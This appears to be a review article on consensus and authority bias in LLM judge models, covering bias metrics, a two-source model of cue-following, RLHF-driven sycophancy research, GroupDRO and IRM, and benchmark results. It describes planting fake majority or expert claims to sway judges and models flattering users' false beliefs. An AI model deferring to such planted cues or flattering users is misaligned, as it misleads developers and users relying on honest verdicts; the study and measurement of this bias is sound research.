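# Consensus and authority bias in LLM judge models, and training that reduces it

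## Judge models, the cues that sway them, and how robustness is measured

A judge model is a large language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. It either picks the better of two answers to a question or scores a single answer. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It caught on because the older ways of grading open-ended writing work badly at scale. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, and they often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Human annotators take time and money (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs-as-Judges*). Judge models are cheaper. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports prices of 0.31 to 7.28 US dollars per thousand verdicts for five language models from 2026.

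A judge model's verdict should depend only on the question and the answers. But if a model prefers answer A, adding a sentence such as "90% of people prefer B" to its prompt may change the verdict, even though the answers are the same. A *cue* is text like this, which favours one answer without bearing on its content. A cue is *spurious* when it carries no information about which answer is correct in that setting. A real majority or expert can be evidence, but in most tests of judge models, researchers invent the majority and attach it to whichever answer they choose.

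### What goes into a judge model and what comes out

Li and colleagues describe a judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item under evaluation and, optionally, a reference answer. It can return a result, an explanation of that result, and feedback on how to improve the item. The type of evaluation can be pointwise (score each item alone), pairwise (pick the better of two) or listwise (rank a whole list). These types do not always agree. For example, a model may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4 but still pick B when it compares the two directly.

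Most tests of bias use pairwise choice. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that without a reference answer, context easily pulls a numerical score up or down, while a direct comparison is less affected. Lukassen and colleagues reuse the prompt from the paper's benchmark, CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). The prompt asks the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and finish with the letter of the winner. It also tells the model to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but it gives no instruction about majorities, experts or citations.

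A *generative* judge writes out its reasons and then a verdict, while a *discriminative* judge returns only numbers. One kind of discriminative judge is the reward model, a language model modified to output a single score for a response instead of text. Another is the typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass.

A reward model typically scores each response separately, so a sentence about what people think of "Assistant B" doesn't refer to anything in its input. Lukassen and colleagues excluded reward models from their study because five of the nine CALM tests they ran change the order of the responses or refer to them by label. A fake citation inside the answer can still affect a reward model's score. When a judge compares two answers, measuring its probabilities can detect effects that don't change its verdict. For example, a cue can raise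 the probability of answer B from 0.20 to 0.45 while the verdict stays with A. If a developer uses that probability as a training reward, the reward rises by the full 0.25.

Judge models' verdicts are mainly used to rank models and to train them. In a benchmark, several models answer the same questions, a judge model picks the winners, and their share of wins determines the ranking. In training, the judge's preferences determine which of its own answers a new model learns to repeat. Errors are worse in training because they carry over to the new model. A judge that favors citations misplaces a few models in a ranking, but in training it can teach a new model to add citations whether or not the sources exist.

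### One question, three prompts

Ye and colleagues illustrate the biases they study with the question of whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. The example shows that a test for bias needs to change very little.

| Version | What the judge model receives |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | The question; answer A, "3.8 is larger"; answer B, "3.11 is larger" |
| Claimed majority | The same text, then: "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question." |
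| Claimed expert | The same text, with the remark "Field experts recommend option B" beside answer B |

Answer A is correct in every row. A judge that picks A on the clean prompt and B on either of the others has reacted to the cue, since nothing else differs. (It may also have changed its verdict by chance, a complication that the metrics below have to deal with.)

The wording and placement of the cue vary between studies. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train models to resist such cues. They put majority claims after all the options and expert claims next to the option the expert favours. They use 24 templates for the majority claims and more than 30 for the expert claims, and draw the percentage in the majority claims from between 50 and 100, so that a model cannot succeed by memorising one phrase. In CALM, the authority cue is an invented source, such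 as a book with an author, year and page number, which the researchers add to one of the answers.

The studies also differ in the kind of answers they use. CALM pairs full written responses to the same question. Wang and colleagues use exam questions cut down to one correct and one incorrect option, which makes the task more like taking a test than comparing two essays. They note as a limitation that their results may not extend to open-ended judging.

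### Four types of bias

*Consensus bias*, which most papers call bandwagon bias, is a shift of the verdict towards the answer that a majority allegedly prefers. *Authority bias* is a shift caused by a claimed expert, institution, study or citation. The two can overlap. For example, one of the majority templates in Wang and colleagues' training data, "Experts generally agree on X", is a claim about both experts and consensus. This overlap matters when a model is trained on one type of bias and tested on the other.

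*Distraction bias* is a change in the verdict caused by an irrelevant remark. The usual example in CALM is a note that one of the assistants loves eating pasta. Since this has no bearing on which answer is better, it tests whether any extra text near the answers is enough to change the verdict.

*Position bias* is a change of verdict caused by the order of the answers. Researchers test for it without adding any text, by swapping the answers and checking whether the judge still picks the same one. Position bias can also distort tests of the other biases. CALM's released data always shows the better response first, so a judge that tends to pick the first response would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order so that the better response came first in half of the items.

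CALM covers twelve biases, including preferences for long answers and for the judge's own writing. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines the four biases described above, and Wang and colleagues train on consensus cues and test on all four.

### Two ways of training a judge

The two most important training methods for reducing these biases are *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) and *reinforcement learning*. SFT trains the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability it assigns to their words. For a prompt with a cue, the example might be a response that reasons its way to the correct answer despite the cue. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores each one (say, 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one), and the update makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Group Relative Policy Optimization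 (GRPO), the variant that Wang and colleagues use, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight responses earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

### Counting verdicts

An unbiased judge gives the same verdicts with the cue as without it. Wang and colleagues write this condition as

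$$P(Y \mid X, B) = P(Y \mid X) \quad \text{for every cue } B,$$

where $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ the output, and they call the property epistemic independence. Nobody can check the equation for all prompts, so researchers send pairs of prompts and count.

Suppose the judge answers $N$ questions. For question $i$, $c_i$ is the correct answer, $y_i$ is the judge's verdict on the clean prompt, $y'_i$ is its verdict on a second run of the same clean prompt, and $\hat{y}_i$ is its verdict on the prompt with the cue. The symbol $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

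**Accuracy** is the share of correct verdicts:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[y_i = c_i], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{cue}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\hat{y}_i = c_i].$$

There are two measures of accuracy with a cue. Right-cue accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when the cue backs the correct answer, and wrong-cue accuracy is the share when it backs an incorrect one. Using only one of them can be misleading. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a judge that rewards a cue does harm only when the cue is on the worse answer, and a judge that penalizes a cue does harm only when it is on the better one. A judge that penalizes citations will therefore look robust if the test puts fake citations only on bad answers.

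**Robustness rate** is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the cue is in place:

$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

Measuring the robustness rate requires no correct answers, which is convenient for open-ended questions. But a judge that gives the same wrong verdict with and without the cue still counts as robust. A judge that always outputs "A" has a robustness rate of 100%, and its accuracy is about 50% if the correct answer comes first half the time.

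**Consistency rate** is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the identical prompt goes out again:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[y'_i = y_i].$$

Language models normally pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7. Some inconsistency remains even at zero, where GPT-4o repeated about 95% of its verdicts on one of the datasets that Lukassen and colleagues used. If a judge has a robustness rate of 90%, the cue explains the changed verdicts if the judge otherwise always repeats itself, but chance could explain most of them if the judge changes 8% of its verdicts at random.

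**Excess**, which Lukassen and colleagues introduce, subtracts the changes that chance would have produced anyway:

$$E = (1-\text{RR}) - (1-\text{CR}) = \text{CR} - \text{RR}.$$

Their median typed decision model looks more robust than their median text-writing judge of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate, but in only three by the excess. The results differ because typed decision models almost never change a verdict by chance. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* reports accuracy and the robustness rate, which do not show how many of the changed verdicts are due to chance.

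The excess errs on the side of caution. Let $q$ be the share of verdicts that the cue alone would change, $r = 1 - \text{CR}$ the share that chance changes, and $s$ the share on which both act. With two options, a verdict that changes twice is back where it started, so the observed share of changes is $1 - \text{RR} = q + r - 2s$. Subtracting $r$ leaves

$$E = q - 2s \le q.$$

Assuming chance acts as often on the prompts with a cue as on the repeats, the excess can understate the cue's effect but never overstate it. If cue and chance also act independently, then $s = qr$ and $E = q(2\,\text{CR} - 1)$. One could solve this for $q$, but Lukassen and colleagues do not use that as their measure. They doubt that cue and chance are independent, since both probably affect close calls, and dividing by $2\,\text{CR} - 1$ would magnify the noise of the least consistent judges.

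**Cue effect** is right-cue accuracy minus wrong-cue accuracy:

$$\text{Cue effect} = \text{Acc}_{\text{right cue}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{wrong cue}}.$$

The name is introduced here for convenience and is not an established term, but anyone can compute the quantity from a table that lists both accuracies. For two-option questions, those that the judge gets right under both cues, or wrong under both, cancel out in the subtraction. The result is the share of questions on which the verdict follows the cue both times, minus the share on which it opposes the cue both times. A judge that ignores the cue scores zero, apart from chance. A negative value means that the judge opposes the cue more often than it follows it, which makes it no more independent than a judge that follows the cue. A zero is weak evidence that a judge ignores the cue, because a judge that follows it on ten questions and opposes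 it on ten others also scores zero. The robustness rate would distinguish between these two judges.

### Two invented judges

Suppose two judge models each answer the same 100 two-option questions three times, once with the clean prompt, once with a right cue and once with a wrong cue. The table shows the number of correct verdicts, and the last column shows the cue effect in percentage points.

| | Clean | Right cue | Wrong cue | Cue effect |
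|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Judge B | 90 | 98 | 75 | 23 |

The wrong cue changes 21 of Judge A's verdicts, which gives a robustness rate of 79%. Since the judge's score falls by 15, 18 correct verdicts must have turned wrong and 3 wrong ones must have turned correct. Those 3 went against the cue, so at least some of the movement looks like noise. Repeating the clean prompt confirms this, as 8 verdicts change, for a consistency rate of 92%. The excess is 92 − 79 = 13 points. If cue and chance were independent, the cue's own share would be 13 / 0.84, or about 15.5 points, which is slightly more than the excess, as the derivation predicts.

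Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only when its whole 95% interval lies above 5 points. Judge A's excess of 13 points on 100 questions is close to that threshold. The lower end of its interval falls somewhere between about 3 and 6 points, depending on how much the 21 verdicts and the 8 verdicts overlap. A larger sample would settle whether the excess counts as a bias.

A wrong cue makes both judges lose 15 correct verdicts out of 100. Judge A falls from 80 to 65 and Judge B from 90 to 75. A paper that reported only the scores with the wrong cue would make B look ten points more resistant, but B also scores ten points higher without a cue. B's cue effect is 23 points and A's is 25. With 100 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of at least four points, so the two-point gap is not evidence of a difference.

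Even the two-point gap is partly a ceiling effect, because a right cue can only correct verdicts that were wrong without it. Judge A starts with 20 wrong verdicts and its score rises by 10, while Judge B starts with 10 and its score rises by 8. Relative to its room for improvement, B responds more strongly to the right cue than A does.

Judge B is the better judge, which may be enough for someone who only wants correct verdicts. But its advantage comes from being able to answer more questions correctly without a cue, and the cue does not sway it noticeably less. Similarly, training can raise a single model's clean accuracy and wrong-cue accuracy by ten points each without reducing the cue's effect. A gain in wrong-cue accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the clean and right-cue figures.

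## Why a judge learns to follow a cue, and when following it is rational

Following a cue can be rational for a judge model when the cue is more reliable than the model's own reading of the answers. If claimed majorities were right nine times out of ten, and the judge could work out the correct answer only seven times out of ten, it would do better by following the majority.

### A judge with two sources

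Suppose a question has two possible answers. The judge's own reading picks the correct one with probability $p$, and a cue points to it with probability $r$. Suppose also that the two are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, an error in the reading doesn't change the probability of an error in the cue.

When the reading and the cue point to different answers, exactly one of them is right. The reading is right and the cue wrong with probability $p(1-r)$, and the reverse happens with probability $r(1-p)$. The chance that the cue is right, given a disagreement, is therefore

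$$P(\text{cue right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{r(1-p)}{r(1-p) + p(1-r)},$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $r > p$. When the reading and the cue agree, the judge should accept their shared answer if $p + r > 1$ and pick the other one if $p + r < 1$. The table works this out for $p = 0.7$.

| How often the cue is right ($r$) | Reading and cue disagree | Cue right when they disagree | Best policy | Accuracy of that policy |
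|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34% of questions | 79% | Follow the cue | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% of questions | 30% | Ignore the cue | 70% |
| 0 | 70% of questions | 0% | Pick the answer the cue does not back | 100% |

With $r = 0.5$, the judge's own reading is right 70% of the time whether or not the cue agrees with it, so the cue adds no information. With $r = 0$, the judge can use the cue to score 100% without reading the answers.

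Reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts pushes a model towards whatever policy scores best on the training data, so the table also predicts what different training sets should produce. Cues that are mostly right should teach the model to defer to them. Cues that are always wrong should teach it to oppose them, which fails when a cue is right. A model that Wang and colleagues trained only on wrong cues did become much less robust to right ones. With balanced cues, the model can improve its score only by using the content of the answers.

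For a judge with $p = 0.7$, any $r$ between 0.3 and 0.7 would seem to do, since its own reading wins throughout that range. But a real judge is surer of some questions than of others. The best way to combine two independent sources is to add their log-odds, counting each source as positive if it favours answer A and negative if it favours B:

$$\text{log-odds of A} = \pm\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;\pm\; \log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

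A cue with $r = 0.6$ has a weight of 0.41. If the judge's own reading is 70% certain, it has a weight of 0.85, and the judge should keep it despite a contrary cue. A reading that is 55% certain has a weight of only 0.20, so the judge should follow the cue instead. The cue's weight is zero only at $r = 0.5$. An optimal policy may exploit a cue that predicts correctness even weakly, which is why Wang and colleagues insist on an even split.

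Adding the log-odds assumes independence. A crowd and a language model may share misconceptions, in which case the sum counts some of the evidence twice. The simpler rule for disagreements, to side with the cue if $r > p$, holds without independence, because removing the cases in which both are right subtracts the same amount from $p$ and $r$.

### Where the habit might come from

Wang and colleagues suggest that judges learn to follow these cues during pretraining and later training on human preferences, where talk of consensus and authority often goes with approval. In the model above, this corresponds to $r$ being well over one half. Their suggestion is plausible, since a phrase like "most doctors recommend" probably accompanies more true claims than false ones. But the evidence they cite, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), is about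 agreement with the user, which is slightly different.

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write responses that the preference model scores highly. If people like being told they are right, the assistant may learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues demonstrated sycophancy with multiple-choice questions in which a user first stated a view, for example on politics or philosophy. They suspected that flaws in human preferences were responsible.

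Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they examined. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. To look for a cause, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data on 23 features, then fitted a model to predict from those features which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

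Preference models showed the same mixture. On 266 misconceptions, the preference model behind Claude 2 favoured a persuasive response that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the error, the model preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions and usually preferred the correction on the others. The 95% is hard to interpret because the agreeing responses were the most convincing of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no reasons. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be the whole explanation.

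### Newer tests of the cause

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe most of the earlier evidence as observational and derive the conditions under which preference training increases agreement. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows with its reward $R$:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta R(x,y)}.$$

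Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. Let $a$ be the probability that the original model agrees with the user's false belief. For small $\beta$, training changes that probability by approximately

$$\beta\, a(1-a)\,\big(\bar{R}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{R}_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where the bars denote the average reward of agreeing and of correcting responses. Agreement rises if agreeing responses earn more on average. The factor $a(1-a)$ is largest when the model is undecided. At $a = 0.05$ it is about a fifth of its value at $a = 0.5$, so a model that is sure of its answer changes little.

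The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. If those choices fit the statistical model used to learn the reward, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. An agreeing response can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower reward than the average correction. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing response to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth, excellent correction to it 99% of the time. The average log-odds is then $(9 \times 0.41 - 4.60)/10 \approx -0.09$, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

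Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake or correcting it. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt that contained a mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, while the correcting responses had it on most prompts. Generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward made agreement more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the rest. This is good evidence that such differences in reward affect behaviour.

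Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, re-examined the human choices in three preference datasets. They checked whether the user had been right and scored how strongly each response validated the user's claim. HH-RLHF uses crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response, minus the share in which they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

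| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Except in Chatbot Arena, people rewarded agreement mainly when the user's claim was valid, so it seems too strong to say that models learn to flatter because annotators like flattery. The two-source model suggests another way the habit could arise. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, agreeing is usually right, and a model can learn "agree with the user" as a general rule even if no annotator rewarded flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the preference labels to test it.

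### From users to judges

These three papers study assistants that agree with the person they are talking to. A judge that sides with "90% of people" is deferring to a third party, and nobody in the conversation has asked for agreement. None of the papers measures whether human raters or reward models favour an answer because a majority or an expert endorses it.

The closest result comes from another test by Sharma and colleagues, in which assistants commented on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Adding "I really like the argument" made the comments more positive, and saying the opposite made them more negative. The remark had no bearing on quality but swayed the evaluation, much as a cue sways a judge's verdict. However, the remark came from the user, and it affected the tone of a comment rather than a choice between two answers.

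There is also some evidence that it matters who holds the opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short user profile before each question and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. A profile of the user for whom the question had been written raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else barely changed it. If part of sycophancy depends on knowing the user, that part may not carry over to anonymous majorities. (Earlier conversations with a different user did raise the rate by about 2 points, so the separation isn't clean.)

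A judge's instructions can also make another model more agreeable. In the same paper, a judge model scored the responses of Llama 3.2 3B during 1,000 steps of GRPO. Its grading instructions emphasized either a value, such as supportiveness, or the opposite of that value. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the instructions that emphasized these values and 36.9% under the opposite instructions, and it was higher for all 20 values when the instructions emphasized them. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went both ways. These results don't explain why the judge itself follows cues.

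The origin hypothesis has decent support for users, but applying it to judges is an extrapolation. Experiments that set $r$ in the training data, as Wang and colleagues' do, can show that a correlation between cue and reward is enough to create or remove the habit, but not that such a correlation originally created it.

### The goal of invariance

Removing the habit does not require knowing its origin. The goal is epistemic independence, defined earlier as $P(Y \mid X, B) = P(Y \mid X)$ for every cue $B$. In the two-source model, the cue must have zero weight under this condition, whatever the value of $r$.

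The idea is older than judge models. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a requirement that changing irrelevant parts of an input should not change a model's prediction. The requirement is "counterfactual" because it compares an input with the same input after only the irrelevant part is altered. Fawkes (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, shows that this invariance implies certain conditional independences between predictions and irrelevant features, but that observing those independences across different inputs does not show how close a model is to being invariant. Testing a judge for invariance therefore means sending it the same question with and without the cue, which is how the robustness rate is measured.

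### Two older training methods

Machine learning researchers tried to train models to ignore spurious cues well before anyone used language models as judges. Wang and colleagues compare their method with two from that earlier work, GroupDRO and IRM.

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples, so a model can rely on a shortcut that works for most of them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Contradictions often contain words like "never", so a negation works as a cue for contradiction. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples combine a negation with a second sentence that follows from the first, and a model can get many of those wrong while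 barely raising its average error.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) divides the examples into groups by cue and correct label, and minimizes the error of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \text{average loss of model } \theta \text{ on group } g.$$

On MultiNLI, GroupDRO at first barely improved accuracy on the worst group, which was 66.4% against 65.7% with ordinary training. A large network can fit every training example, and training error is then near zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 77.7% with GroupDRO and 66.0% with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 81.4% and 82.8% respectively. GroupDRO requires group labels for the examples during training, but not afterwards.

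For a judge, the natural groups are examples with a right cue and examples with a wrong one. A judge that always follows the cue scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, while a judge with $p = 0.7$ that ignores the cue scores 70% on both, so its worst-group accuracy is higher. Wang and colleagues instead put examples with a cue in one group and examples without a cue in the other. If right cues outnumber wrong ones, average accuracy in the first group can be high even when the judge fails on every wrong cue. Their comparison may therefore understate what GroupDRO could achieve with a finer division.

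IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for relationships that stay the same across several sources of data, called environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate it with photographs of cows, which stand on green pasture 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. The shape of a cow is the same in both. IRM searches for a representation $\Phi$ of the input such that a single classifier $w$ on top of it is the best possible one in every environment at once:

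$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e \text{Err}_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to } w \text{ minimizing } \text{Err}_e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ for every environment } e.$$

Solving this exactly is hard, so in practice the training adds a penalty that grows when changing the classifier would still reduce the error in some environment.

For a judge, the equivalent of the pasture could be a majority claim that is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The best weight for the cue is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in the first and $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the second. No single weight is optimal in both, so IRM should drop the cue. The weight of the judge's own reading is 0.85 in both environments, so IRM can keep it. If the environments are the same size, the cue is right 85% of the time in the pooled data, and a judge trained on that data would learn to follow it.

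Minimizing the worst error across these two environments wouldn't help either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors, and every mixture of 80% and 90% leaves the cue more reliable than the judge. Grouping the data by whether the cue is right or wrong would help, because weighting the two groups equally gives $r = 0.5$. IRM would also miss the cue if it were right 90% of the time in both environments, because nothing in the data would mark it as spurious.

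Conflict data fixes $r$ at one half directly, by planting half of the cues on correct answers and half on wrong ones. Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs no environment labels, but this matters less here because whoever plants the cues already knows which group each example belongs to.

### Should a judge ignore good evidence?

The most serious objection to training a judge for invariance to a cue is that following the cue can make the judge more accurate. In the first row of the table above, the cue is right 90% of the time and the judge 70%, so ignoring the cue lowers accuracy by 20 points. People routinely defer to doctors and engineers for the same reason, and they are mostly right to.

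A theoretical result also supports this. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives an example where the correlation between the correct label and an irrelevant attribute, the "nuisance", varies between test sets. The best representation under a weaker requirement performs at least as well as representations that are fully independent of the nuisance on every test set, and better on at least one. Full independence can hurt performance when the nuisance is mixed into the useful part of the input, because knowing the nuisance then helps to correct for it. A planted sentence is separate from the answers, and ignoring it doesn't reduce a judge's accuracy when $r$ is one half, but does when $r$ is higher.

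One reply is that a developer who uses a judge wants an assessment of the answers. If the prompt says that 90% of people prefer B and the judge returns B for that reason, the developer has learned nothing new. A developer who has a trustworthy vote can combine it with the judge's verdict afterwards by adding the log-odds. If the judge's own reading favours A with 70% certainty and an expert favours B with 90% certainty, the combined probability of B is 79%, as in the table, and the developer can see what each source contributed. If the judge has already taken the expert's opinion into account, adding it afterwards counts it twice.

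The other reply is that $r$ doesn't stay fixed. Anyone can write "experts recommend this answer", and the incentive to do so grows once people know that the judge follows such cues. Suppose genuine cues are right 90% of the time and the judge can't tell them from planted ones. If planted cues always support wrong answers, following cues becomes less accurate than the judge's own reading once more than about 22% of all cues are planted. If planted cues are right half the time, the threshold is 50%. Training a model against the judge creates the same incentive, even if nobody intends to deceive the judge.

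These replies are convincing for bare claims in text that an interested party could have written. They are less convincing for citations, which are part of an answer's content. A judge of factual quality should consider whether a cited study exists and supports the claim. Ignoring the citation would be as wrong as trusting it blindly, so the judge should check it if it can.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their training makes a model reject good advice. They gave Qwen3-4B expert claims that always backed the correct answer. These claims raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 84.7% before training, and from 76.7% to 89.3% after. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to verify authority claims instead of rejecting them. But a model that satisfied $P(Y \mid X, B) = P(Y \mid X)$ would gain nothing from a right cue, and this one gained 12.7 points after training, compared with 7.3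 before. If the test had 150 questions, which would fit the percentages, the gains differ by only 8 questions, so the difference may be noise. Either verification or deference could explain a gain from right cues. Telling them apart requires wrong expert claims on the same questions, which this experiment did not include.

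## Tests that plant a fake majority or a fake expert

In controlled tests, an invented majority has a weak effect on the verdicts of judge models from 2026. An invented citation has a strong effect, but it tends to shift verdicts away from the answer that contains it. The main 2024 benchmark did not show this because, for these cues, it counted how many verdicts changed but not which answer the changes favored.

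### The early benchmarks

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a benchmark called CoBBLEr to test language models for six biases, including bandwagon and distraction. According to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, about 40% of comparisons showed signs of bias. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* that fake references sway both human judges and language models.

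Ye and colleagues tested fake majorities and fake authorities in CALM. They claimed majorities of 60, 70, 80 or 90%, and had GPT-4-Turbo invent books, web addresses and quotations from famous people. For each cue, six judges compared 150 pairs of responses from preference datasets, which label the better response to each question. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, converted from the published rates. The last column shows how many changed when the judges received the same prompt twice without a cue.

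| Judge | Claimed majority | Fake citation | Remark about pasta | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31.2 | 33.8 | 28.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 36.2 | 15.4 | 27.1 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 31.0 | 20.4 | 18.6 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 39.0 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 29.0 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 9.6 |

A claimed majority changed more verdicts than chance in every judge. For GPT-4o, however, a remark that one assistant loves pasta changed just as many, so its 21 verdicts are no evidence that it defers to majorities in particular. Claude 3.5 is the clearest case of consensus bias, with 39 changes for the majority and 12 for the pasta. Fake citations changed hardly more of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts than chance did. (The comparison with chance is approximate, since the last column covers all 439 pairs in the set and the first two columns only 150.)

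The size of the majority made no significant difference overall, although Claude 3.5 reacted to it more than GPT-4o did. Citations of web addresses interfered with the verdicts less than citations of books or quotations did. Ye and colleagues describe authority bias as an open preference for answers with citations, but a robustness rate doesn't show whether verdicts changed in favor of the cited answer or against it. They also don't specify which answer received the citation, though in their example it is the worse one. Lukassen and colleagues found that most citations in the released data belong to other questions. If the judges saw that version, they often read an answer about one topic with a source about another.

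### Preference pairs and exam questions

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, resist these cues better than ordinary ones. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70b, a version of that Llama model trained on R1's reasoning. The fifth model is GPT-4o. All five judged pairs of responses from four preference datasets and answered ten-option exam questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. The false claim always favoured a wrong answer.

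The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost because of the cue, averaged here over the four datasets of each type.

| Model | Majority, preference pairs | Majority, exam questions | Authority, preference pairs | Authority, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7 | −1 | +5 | −7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −37 | +1 | −1 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −3 | 0 | −22 |
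| R1-70b (reasoning) | −28 | −3 | +3 | −20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −21 | −2 | +3 | −11 |

A false majority greatly lowers most models' accuracy on preference pairs but barely affects it on exam questions, while a false authority does the reverse. The largest drop was on the Emerton-DPO dataset, where a false majority cut Llama's accuracy from 75% to 19%. Each pair has only two answers, so Llama chose the one the false majority favored in 81% of the pairs.

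The fake majority may have swayed the models on exam questions even though their accuracy fell little there. If a model has already picked a wrong option, a cue that moves it to another wrong option leaves its accuracy unchanged. GPT-4o changed its answer to 63% of the chemistry questions after the cue, yet its accuracy fell by only 10 points. Some of these changes must be chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, but nobody can say how many without a repeat of the clean prompt.

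The paper concludes that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to a false majority and, on preference data, no more robust than ordinary models. But in its own results, DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3 on all four preference datasets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama on three of the four. Reasoning seems to have reduced the bias in both families without removing it. However, two families are a small sample, and GPT-4o, which has no explicit reasoning, lost the least accuracy of all.

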